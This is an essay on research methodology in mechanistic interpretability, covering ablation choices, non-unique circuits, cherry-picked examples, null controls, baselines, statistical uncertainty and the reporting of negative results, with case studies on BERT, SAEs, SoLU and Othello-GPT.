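The percentage of a model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Dividing first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher percentages on the real data. They also found that the percentages varied widely between prompts,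 with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. The claim that the circuit matches the model is therefore fair only if it includes the words "on average".

Miller and colleagues argue that often none of these procedures is the single right one, because different ablations test different things. They show this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only information about the position of each word, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another input preserves the information, so the connection seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the model needs the connection at all, while swapping in a value from another input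 tests only whether the model needs it to carry information that varies between inputs.

Replacing the outputs of attention heads with zeros in GPT-2 small tests for everything the model needs to produce a name, including whatever tells it that a name should come next. Replacing them with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. Miller and colleagues advise authors to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform.

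More recent work has used the task or graded the claim without settling how faithful the circuit is. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, for example, studies where GPT-2 small gets the task wrong. *Verdicts* credits Miller and colleagues with showing that the circuit's score drops below 0.50 when the replacement values come from other prompts. Miller and colleagues report a drop, but their text doesn't give that number.

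### "A" circuit or "the" circuit

Writing "the circuit" can imply that there is only one. The clearest reason to avoid this is that Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a single XOR network. They counted two explanations as incompatible only if both addressed the same behaviour at the same level of simplification, and either proposed different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network. So they didn't count a brief description and a detailed one as incompatible.

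When they varied the size of their networks, none had exactly one valid interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't help, because several were equally simple, and they question whether one extra component is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so they don't know whether the whole network contains any valid circuit. If it does, it contains at least 3,209.

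Nobody has shown that large language models have this many competing circuits. But most circuit discovery methods stop after finding one circuit, so they give no evidence that it is the only one. Lan and colleagues cite a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism.

In most cases, authors can avoid implying that a circuit is unique by introducing it as "a circuit". Wang and colleagues use "a Circuit" in their title, and write "the circuit" once readers know which one they mean. Authors who do want to claim that a circuit is unique should report how they searched for alternatives. Those who only want to predict or control the model can say so instead.

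### A proposal for grading claims

*Verdicts* is part of a website on "mechanistic validity" and lists no authors. It proposes five tiers, each including the requirements of the tiers before it.

| Tier | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | An ablation with a larger effect than a random ablation of the same size |
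| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour, has much less effect on unrelated behaviours, and holds up across different prompts, ablation methods or random seeds |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism also appears on new kinds of prompt or in other sizes of model |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, and the explanation has made a new quantitative prediction that turned out to be correct |

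A claim moves up only when it meets every condition for the next tier, so strong evidence of one kind can't make up for a serious gap elsewhere. Two verdicts fall outside the tiers. A claim is "underdetermined" when the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed" when the evidence contradicts it. Under the scheme, authors also state their strongest and weakest evidence, the scope of the claim and what they would need to reach the next tier. This is useful even for authors who don't care about the tiers.

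The grades themselves are less convincing. The page puts the name-copying circuit in the second tier, for claims that haven't established sufficiency, but the original paper's 87% figure comes from a test of sufficiency. It is less clear whether the result holds across ablation methods and whether the heads affect only this task. The page also puts modular addition in the top tier on the grounds that the algorithm explains every weight matrix, but Nanda has acknowledged gaps. If the results of Méloux and colleagues carry over to larger networks, many claims in the upper tiers may also be underdetermined.

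This is one of several proposals, and there is no sign yet that the field has adopted it. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating methods on five dimensions, including stability and whether people can understand the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) focuses on whether authors state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten papers for this, including the name-copying study.

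### Rewriting an overclaim

The first draft of a paper on the name-copying circuit might contain the sentence "We discovered the circuit that language models use to understand who receives an object." A writer can fix it in stages.

1. **Name the model.** "We discovered the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to understand who receives an object." The experiments covered one model. A preliminary look at the next size up, GPT-2 medium, suggested that it behaves in a more complicated way.
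2. **Name the prompts.** "We discovered the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names in sentences from 15 templates, where one name appears twice." This also removes "understand", which the researchers didn't test.
3. **Fix the article and the verb.** "We found a circuit of 26 attention heads that is sufficient for GPT-2 small to favour the right name in sentences from 15 templates, where one of two names appears twice." The sentence no longer implies that the circuit is unique, but "sufficient" is still vague.
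4. **Give the metric and the intervention.** "In GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates where one of two names appears twice, a circuit of 26 attention heads keeps 87% of the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when we replace all other attention-head outputs with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names."

The last version is accurate but hard to remember. It belongs in the results section, where a sceptical reader will look for it. The abstract could read: "A circuit of 26 attention heads preserves most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on a set of template sentences when we ablate the other heads." This is narrow but unhedged, so it fits Carlini's advice to state the clean version of a result.

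The real abstract takes a similar approach. Wang and colleagues name the model, the task and the number of heads, and say that they evaluated their explanation on faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They add that although these criteria support the explanation, "they also point to remaining gaps in our understanding". The body of the paper describes these gaps, which include the role of the MLPs and several checks that the researchers didn't have time to run on the heads that detect repeated names.

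## Presenting evidence without cherry-picking

A carefully worded claim can still mislead if the examples behind it are unrepresentative. Readers of an interpretability write-up usually see a handful of inputs that activate a neuron or feature, out of thousands the researcher could have shown. Cherry-picking means showing the ones that suit the claim without explaining the choice. Researchers can do this without bad intentions, and a neutral-sounding rule, such as "show the inputs that activate this neuron most", can have the same effect.

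### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons. They put 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers its final layer produces to summarize each sentence. They treated each number as one neuron's activation, sorted the sentences by that number, and read the ten with the highest values.

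Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those asking what a song means. In one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers rated sets of ten sentences for whether the sentences shared a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons), or ten sentences drawn at random. The raters knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they were chosen.

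| Source of the ten sentences | Sets rated | Both raters found a pattern | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences are real, since two people rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly chosen sentences. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

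Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four collections occupy different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Ten sentences are also only 0.006% of the Quora collection, so a reader learns almost nothing about how the neuron responds to the others.

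### Choosing and rating examples

The first remedy is to choose a selection rule before looking at the examples, and to state it in the paper. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 200 features at random from each SAE they scored, leaving out any that were active less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They report how many features this excluded (0.1% for an ordinary SAE), so readers can see that the exclusion hardly matters. Their figure shows only some of the highest-scoring features, but they say so and provide all the others as supplementary material.

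Authors can give readers a fairer idea of what a method produces by putting random examples beside the chosen ones. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda asks authors to say how cherry-picked their qualitative evidence is and ideally to include a random selection for context. Random examples tend to be less flattering. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a random sample of SAE features from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. One feature responds to "Development" in phrases about economics and would look good in a paper. Another has a description that covers hyphens, commas, prepositions and several other things, and its top examples have little in common.

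Examples should also come from across the activation range. A feature might respond most strongly to the word "security" but weakly to many other words, and a list of top examples would hide this. To score a feature, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the feature's top examples and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of these texts activated it at varying strengths and half didn't activate it, so guessing would score 50%. A description that fits only the strongest examples will miss many weaker ones, and one that is too broad will include texts that don't activate the feature.

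Researchers can do something similar with a whole dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four datasets into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, so some directions in BERT probably keep their meaning across datasets, although the top-ten lists couldn't identify them.

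Whoever judges the examples shouldn't know which ones are supposed to support the claim. Raters also need random sets mixed in with the real ones, because in the BERT study at least one of the two raters saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets. One rater found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25. If the first had rated only random sentences and the second only neurons, the difference between the raters would have looked like a difference between neurons and random sentences. Each person should therefore rate some of both, and the write-up should include how often they agreed.

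None of this would have exposed neuron 221 if all the sentences had come from Quora. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Lan and colleagues suggest testing on random or complete slices of the data and reporting the cases that go wrong.

### Null controls

Even a fair sample of results can mislead if the method finds something wherever it is applied. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers have the same problem and should run null controls, which apply a method where there is nothing to find.

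The paper turns this into a statistical test. For a probe, the steps are:

1. Train the probe on the real model's activations and record its accuracy.
2. Give the model new random weights, train a new probe on it, and repeat this *B* times.
3. Count how many of the random models did at least as well as the real one, and calculate *p* = (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1).

One experiment compared BERT with 100 random versions of the model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the real BERT predicted whether a review was positive much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random versions. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random versions, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

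An author with these results could no longer present the probe's accuracy as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the probe can probably learn from its own training data that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the test was fairly small and later layers showed a rising trend relative to the random models.

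Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the randomised models kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors the network starts with for each token, and others had random embeddings too. As a further control, they replaced the trained model's embeddings with noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared, so that repeated tokens no longer had the same input vector.

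A language model described each feature. To score the feature, a language model then judged whether the tokens marked in a text matched that description. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The noise control scored close to chance, so the method does not give everything a high score. Unlike the noise control, the random networks had a consistent vector for each token.

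One feature from a random network responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is a far grander description of the feature than "the letters S-t-a-r-k".

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features in random models mostly activated on one or a few tokens. So the trained networks contained something that the random ones lacked and the usual scores didn't detect. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming SAEs learn nothing from training.

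Heap and colleagues acknowledge that *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an influential early SAE study, found that such scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks. In their own experiments, the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual, because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, while a useful chess concept needn't be rare.

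A more basic objection is that a random network, unlike a dead salmon, still transforms its input, and an SAE may be describing that transformation correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility. It is a good reason not to call the features false, but it doesn't justify claiming that they reveal what the model *learned*. The choice of control depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels, randomising one block of layers tests whether those layers matter, and using a partly trained model tests whether the result needed the full training run. Authors should say which control they used.

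*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these tests need not take much compute, which is true for probes but less so for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to train each SAE, so twenty random controls, the fewest that can give a *p* below 0.05, would take about 240 hours. Many researchers will only manage a few, but even a few can reveal that a metric gives everything the same score.

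The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That seems reasonable for a notebook or a post written to get ideas from readers, but a write-up with a headline claim is no longer exploratory.

### Baselines

A null control checks whether a method reports something when it shouldn't. A baseline, which is a simpler or more established alternative, shows whether the method is worth using. Nanda complains that interpretability papers often show a method getting "decent" results, which supports only the weak claim that it works at all. He also warns that authors naturally put more effort into their own method than into its competitors. Beating a baseline is weak evidence that a method is better unless they also made a serious attempt to tune the baseline.

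Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by crippling SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained some SAEs with the encoder's vectors frozen at random values and others with the decoder frozen at random directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

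They compared these with ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The paper's main comparison gives the following scores, with baselines that come close to the real thing:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from the single best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
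| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the concept-detection result, the baseline achieves 19 of the 22 points by which the trained SAE beats guessing (0.72 against 0.50). Without that baseline, 0.72 would look like good evidence that training found features for these concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE with 73,728 features will contain some that match a concept by chance, and the test then picks the best one. This automatic selection is a form of cherry-picking, and it is hard to notice because nobody chose the example by hand.

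One weakness of the comparison is that the closest matches in reconstruction and fact editing come from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, which leaves a lot of room to learn. With the decoder completely frozen, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Writing that "random SAEs match trained ones" would therefore be misleading. The researchers chose the soft version partly because they had noticed that ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions. They call their results a critique of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

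They also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Reporting only the variance explained would have hidden this difference.

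Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 case study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. An author who recommends SAEs for a task therefore has to compare them with the methods people would otherwise use. A comparison with random baselines isn't enough, since a method may beat a random version of itself and still do worse than something simpler.

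### Reporting uncertainty

A difference of 0.03 between two methods may disappear when someone runs them again. Nanda suggests that authors ask how consistent their results would be across several similar experiments, and whether the results are clearly distinguishable from noise. To answer that, authors need to know what varied between experiments.

Variation across prompts takes the least compute to check. One method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws a new sample from the original prompts, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. This often requires no new runs because the model has already processed the prompts.

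The bootstrap can make a result look too certain if the prompts are near copies of one another. The sentences in the name-copying study came from 15 templates, so testing 100,000 of them gives strong evidence about those templates but much weaker evidence about other phrasings of the task. Resampling whole templates would usually give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

Small counts also need confidence intervals. In the BERT study, raters agreed on a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and for 4 of 29 random sets. Standard 95% intervals are roughly 61–91% and 5–31%, so the difference is convincing. For neurons tested on Quora alone, raters agreed on 3 of 5, and the interval of about 23–88% is too wide to support any conclusion about Quora.

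Random seeds are the starting values that determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Training with different seeds tests whether a finding holds beyond one run. Heap and colleagues used five seeds, but only for their smallest model. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds at one setting, but their main curves come from one seed. Their description scores come from a single run, so the small gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is hard to interpret. "Error bars show the standard deviation over three seeds" is more useful than "error bars show uncertainty" because readers can tell what the bars leave out.

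*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like a survey average. Citing a 2025 variance analysis of one automated circuit-search method, it reports that circuits can vary with minor experimental choices. An author can rerun the search on resampled prompts, with different seeds and with other reasonable settings, then report how often each component appears. A head that appears in 95 of 100 runs deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40, but the two would look the same in a diagram of a single circuit.

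Uncertainty estimates can miss cases where several incompatible circuits fit equally well, as in the tiny XOR networks, because a quirk in the search method may make it keep returning the same circuit. In such cases the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. This is feasible for a toy network, but nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so most authors can report only the alternatives they found.

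Nanda also wants stricter thresholds than the usual *p* < 0.05. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74% of findings with *p* ≤ 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. For exploratory work, where a researcher may have tried a vast number of hypotheses, he is sceptical of any *p*-value above 0.001. The random-model test would need at least 999 random networks to reach that level. This is impractical for methods that need a lot of compute, so the argument there has to rely more on the size of the difference.

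### When one example is enough

Neuron 221 alone was enough to show that a neuron's top examples can suggest different meanings on different datasets. The researchers needed the other neurons only to show that the problem was common. A single counterexample can likewise refute a general claim. For example, one SAE that scores well but misses most of the true features disproves the claim that a high score guarantees an SAE has found them.

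Other claims need more evidence, and Nanda recommends several different kinds over many similar experiments. His test is how well you could predict the second experiment's result from the first's. Suppose an experiment succeeds 90% of the time if a claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One success triples the odds in favour of the claim. A success in a second, independent experiment of the same quality triples them again, to nine times the original. But if the second experiment shares the first one's flaw and succeeds whenever the first does, its success leaves the odds at three times the original.

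It can be hard to tell whether two kinds of evidence are different. Partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on reconstruction, description scores, concept detection and fact editing, even though these look like four separate tests. Reporting all four without a baseline would therefore make the case for an SAE look stronger than it is. Heap and colleagues learned more from a fifth, much cruder measure, the number of different tokens that activate a feature, because it could distinguish a trained network from a random one.

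## Reporting failed hypotheses and negative results

The value of a result also depends on how many other ideas the researcher tried before it. Suppose someone tests twenty false hypotheses about a network in independent experiments, and counts anything with *p* < 0.05 as a finding. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least that strong when there is nothing to find.) Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is:

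1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a paper describes only the hypothesis that survived, readers will think the author had one idea and tested it once.

Twenty tests is a small number in this field. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and testing each of them at *p* < 0.05 would give about seven false positives on average if none of the heads did anything relevant. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 for twenty tests and about 0.00035 for 144. But this requires knowing how many tests were run, and a researcher who has glanced at several hundred plots may not know.

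### What a surviving hypothesis is worth

This is why Nanda distrusts exploratory results unless *p* is below 0.001. Imagine 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are true, and experiments that detect a true one 80% of the time at the usual threshold. Applying stricter thresholds to the same data gives roughly these results:

| Threshold | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Chance that a survivor is true |
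|---|---|---|---|
| *p* < 0.05 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 46% |
| *p* < 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| *p* < 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |

A hypothesis that passes the usual threshold is slightly more likely to be false than true. The strictest threshold removes nearly all the false positives, but it also misses more than two-thirds of the true hypotheses, so researchers who use it need more data. These results depend heavily on the assumption that 5% of the hypotheses tested are true, and a researcher with good intuitions may start with a higher percentage.

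The example also helps explain why so few of the weaker psychology findings that Nanda cites in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* could be replicated. A true hypothesis would give a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05 about 21% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so such a result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about five. A *p*-value below 0.01 multiplies them by nearly 60.

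Formal significance tests are fairly rare in machine learning, as Nanda admits, but picking the best of several scores causes the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on SAE features with standard classifiers on 113 datasets, hoping that the SAE probes would do better where data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors say that the SAE probes at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets. However, the researchers had picked the best method by its score on the test data. When they chose using separate validation data, as a practitioner would, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

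Another apparent win came from combining information across all the tokens in a prompt, which raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the team gave the baseline a similar ability. Kantamneni and Engels write that this kept happening and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". If they had stopped after the first good result, they would have published a false claim without feeling dishonest.

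### Labelling results as predicted or post-hoc

Nanda asks authors to track which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which came afterwards. If a result led them to the claim, it is post-hoc evidence and can't also count as a successful prediction.

An author can easily keep track by writing a dated note before each important experiment, giving the hypothesis, the expected result and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The author can then label each experiment in the write-up and give a rough count of the ideas that failed. For example, the write-up might include, "We considered about a dozen explanations for this head. We got this one from reading its attention patterns, then tested it once on 500 new prompts." Readers can use the count to discount the evidence, even though it is imprecise.

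Post-hoc results are unavoidable in interpretability, since researchers often have to look at a network before they can guess what it does. They can then use the guess to make a prediction and test it on data they haven't seen. Nanda suggests running a more decisive experiment at the end of a project, when researchers know what the best evidence would look like. Even a confirmed prediction isn't proof, as his mistake about a small network's algorithm shows.

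### Three failures with the same problem

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and so spread features across many neurons. Researchers have published the problems they encountered when trying to prevent superposition, to reverse engineer a circuit despite it, and to undo it with SAEs.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried prevention. They changed the function that computes neuron outputs in a transformer's MLP layers to:

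SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger weights. Multiplying a signal by its softmax weights leaves it almost unchanged if it is concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks it to a quarter of its size if it is spread evenly over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1). The researchers hoped this would push training towards one feature per neuron.

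Using the SoLU activation function alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. This loss disappeared when SoLU was followed by LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step. Some of the authors then rated 60 neurons from each of five ordinary models and five SoLU models, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they quickly found a plausible meaning for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models, the difference was smaller, at 33% for ordinary neurons and only 42% for SoLU neurons.

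Elhage and colleagues also explained how their method might be hiding features. LayerNorm gives the same output for a signal as for a quarter of that signal, so it can restore what SoLU has shrunk. The neurons look cleaner because researchers examine them before the LayerNorm, but other features may still get through in activations too small to notice. The team listed this among the key results near the top of their web article, though they still considered SoLU a net gain.

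They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the ratings too. The raters had seen only text that activated a neuron strongly, and further experiments suggested that such text was a poorer guide to the neuron's weaker activations than the team had hoped. The note refers readers to *Towards Monosemanticity*, the early SAE study, which examined examples from the full range of activations. By then the team had moved from preventing superposition to extracting features from models that already had it.

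In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how the early MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B look up which sport an athlete plays. They chose this circuit expecting a lot of superposition. They used prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in three sports. They reduced the circuit to two attention layers, which combine the parts of the name, and five MLP layers, after which a linear probe could read off the sport.

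They then tested the hypothesis that the first few of those five layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, and the rest look up the sport that goes with the code. If so, a probe on the scrambling layers should do no better than chance on athletes it wasn't trained on, because the codes would have no pattern. Instead, accuracy improved steadily from layer to layer, so the strong version of the hypothesis was false. A weaker version, in which the layers do a bit of both, was very hard to confirm or refute. The team essentially gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work.

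Nanda and colleagues published this as five forum posts. They pointed out that 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers, so the data left many explanations open. But even this unusually frank account was incomplete. The first post mentioned experiments on a toy model that should have appeared in the fourth, and a commenter couldn't find them there. The authors replied that they had run several and left them out because the results were all negative.

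One of the authors later wrote that hardly anyone seemed to have built on the project, although it had led that author away from research on full reverse engineering. The posts had recommended using tools such as probes and SAEs to study how models represent facts instead of how they look them up.

The same team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had failed a practical test. The task was to detect users with harmful intentions, including when a prompt contained a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to do better on the new prompts than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

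On the new prompts, the ordinary probe scored above 0.99 on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe that used only one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used around 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

SAEs did help reveal unintended differences between the datasets. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. This also helped the ordinary probe, which would presumably have learned them too.

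Smith and colleagues didn't think the material was a good fit for a paper, so they released it as informal notes, with a couple of "TODO" markers still in the text. The forum LessWrong promoted the post partly because it reported negative results.

The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. His team now aims to check exploratory work after two weeks by looking for an objective task that can show whether they have found anything true and useful.

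Nanda considers negative results on promising hypotheses a contribution, but he thinks many reviewers don't. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues published their mostly negative results at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Korznikov and colleagues cite the growing number of such results as their reason for comparing trained SAEs with random baselines, which came close to matching them.

### When a failure is informative

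An experiment can fail because the hypothesis is false, but Nanda cautions that projects can also fail through incompetence or bad luck. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a failure without some evidence that the researchers were competent.

Authors who report that a method failed a test have to show that a working method would probably have passed. Suppose a method that doesn't work fails the test 95% of the time. If bugs or poor settings would make a working method fail half the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the method doesn't work by only 1.9 (0.95 / 0.5). If careful work cuts that rate from half to 10%, a failure multiplies the odds by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.1).

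A positive control, a case where the experiment ought to succeed, can help show this. The ordinary probe in the harmful-intent study is a partial positive control. Its near-perfect score shows that the activations contain the information and that the labels make sense, but not that a good SAE would have passed. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even an ideal SAE might lose such a comparison, since a complicated concept may need more features than the probe can use. Smith and colleagues concede that they are no longer sure whether a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on their task.

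A better control would use artificial data with known features, like the data Korznikov and colleagues created for a different test. If probes on the true features also performed worse than the ordinary probe, the probe comparison would be weak evidence about whether SAEs had found those features.

Readers also need to know that the researchers made a serious attempt. Smith and colleagues worried that their original SAEs had never been trained on a chat model's own replies, so they retrained some from scratch on conversations and fine-tuned others. The fine-tuned SAEs did better, but closed only about half the gap. Without this retraining, a reader could reasonably have blamed the training data. The team also tried two ways of selecting features, which gave similar results.

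If authors report that they found no difference, they should state how large a difference they could have detected. Suppose a researcher tests two probes on separate sets of 100 prompts, and both are right about 80% of the time. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is:

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.057

The researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at *p* < 0.05 only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 16 percentage points. The researcher would therefore probably miss a 10-point difference between the probes. With 3,850 prompts in each set, the detectable difference falls to about 2.6 points. Smith and colleagues found no clear difference between most of their ways of fine-tuning SAEs, but added that their setup might have been too noisy to show one.

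An informative failure can still leave its cause unclear. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether harmful intent was not a simple combination of a few concepts or the SAEs had missed the relevant ones. They didn't consider their result strong enough by itself to justify changing direction, but they changed direction because other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering models and removing knowledge from them.

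### Where dead ends can go

Many failures are too small for their own write-up, but reading about them would save someone else a week. Nanda complains that the standard paper format rewards whatever authors can defend and leaves out much of what they learned, which may include why the experiments kept breaking, which settings are fiddly and what confused them for months. When this material goes in an appendix, he likes to make it the first one.

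An appendix stays with the paper, so it suits failed experiments that readers checking the paper's claim would want to see. A companion post can be more speculative. Researchers can also publish a chronological log of their work, or release small preliminary results, as Anthropic does in updates on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

Nanda split his work on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello, into three posts. Earlier researchers had used a non-linear probe to recover the board state from the model's activations. The main post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, shows that a linear probe also works if it classifies pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. The second post gives ideas for future work, and the third describes the research process.

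The third post, which covers about 20 hours of work, is roughly his notes turned into prose, and he deliberately left it fairly unpolished. He started with the attention heads and made little progress. He then wanted to use activation patching on two similar games, but couldn't see a principled way to change one move without disrupting all the later ones, so he changed the last one. This led him to a neuron that restored 75% of the effect by itself. When he looked at the positions that activated it most, he found a clear pattern only after swapping the colours on alternate turns. He guessed that the model represents the colours as "mine" and "theirs", and trained a linear probe to test this.

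Readers of the log can see that the evidence from the neuron came before the hypothesis, and that the probe tested a prediction. They can also see that Nanda missed a hint when he came across heads that attend only to every other move. Anyone planning a similar project can learn that he spent about four hours on visualisations and needed much less. He warns against generalising from this one example because he thinks he was lucky.

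### The case against telling everything

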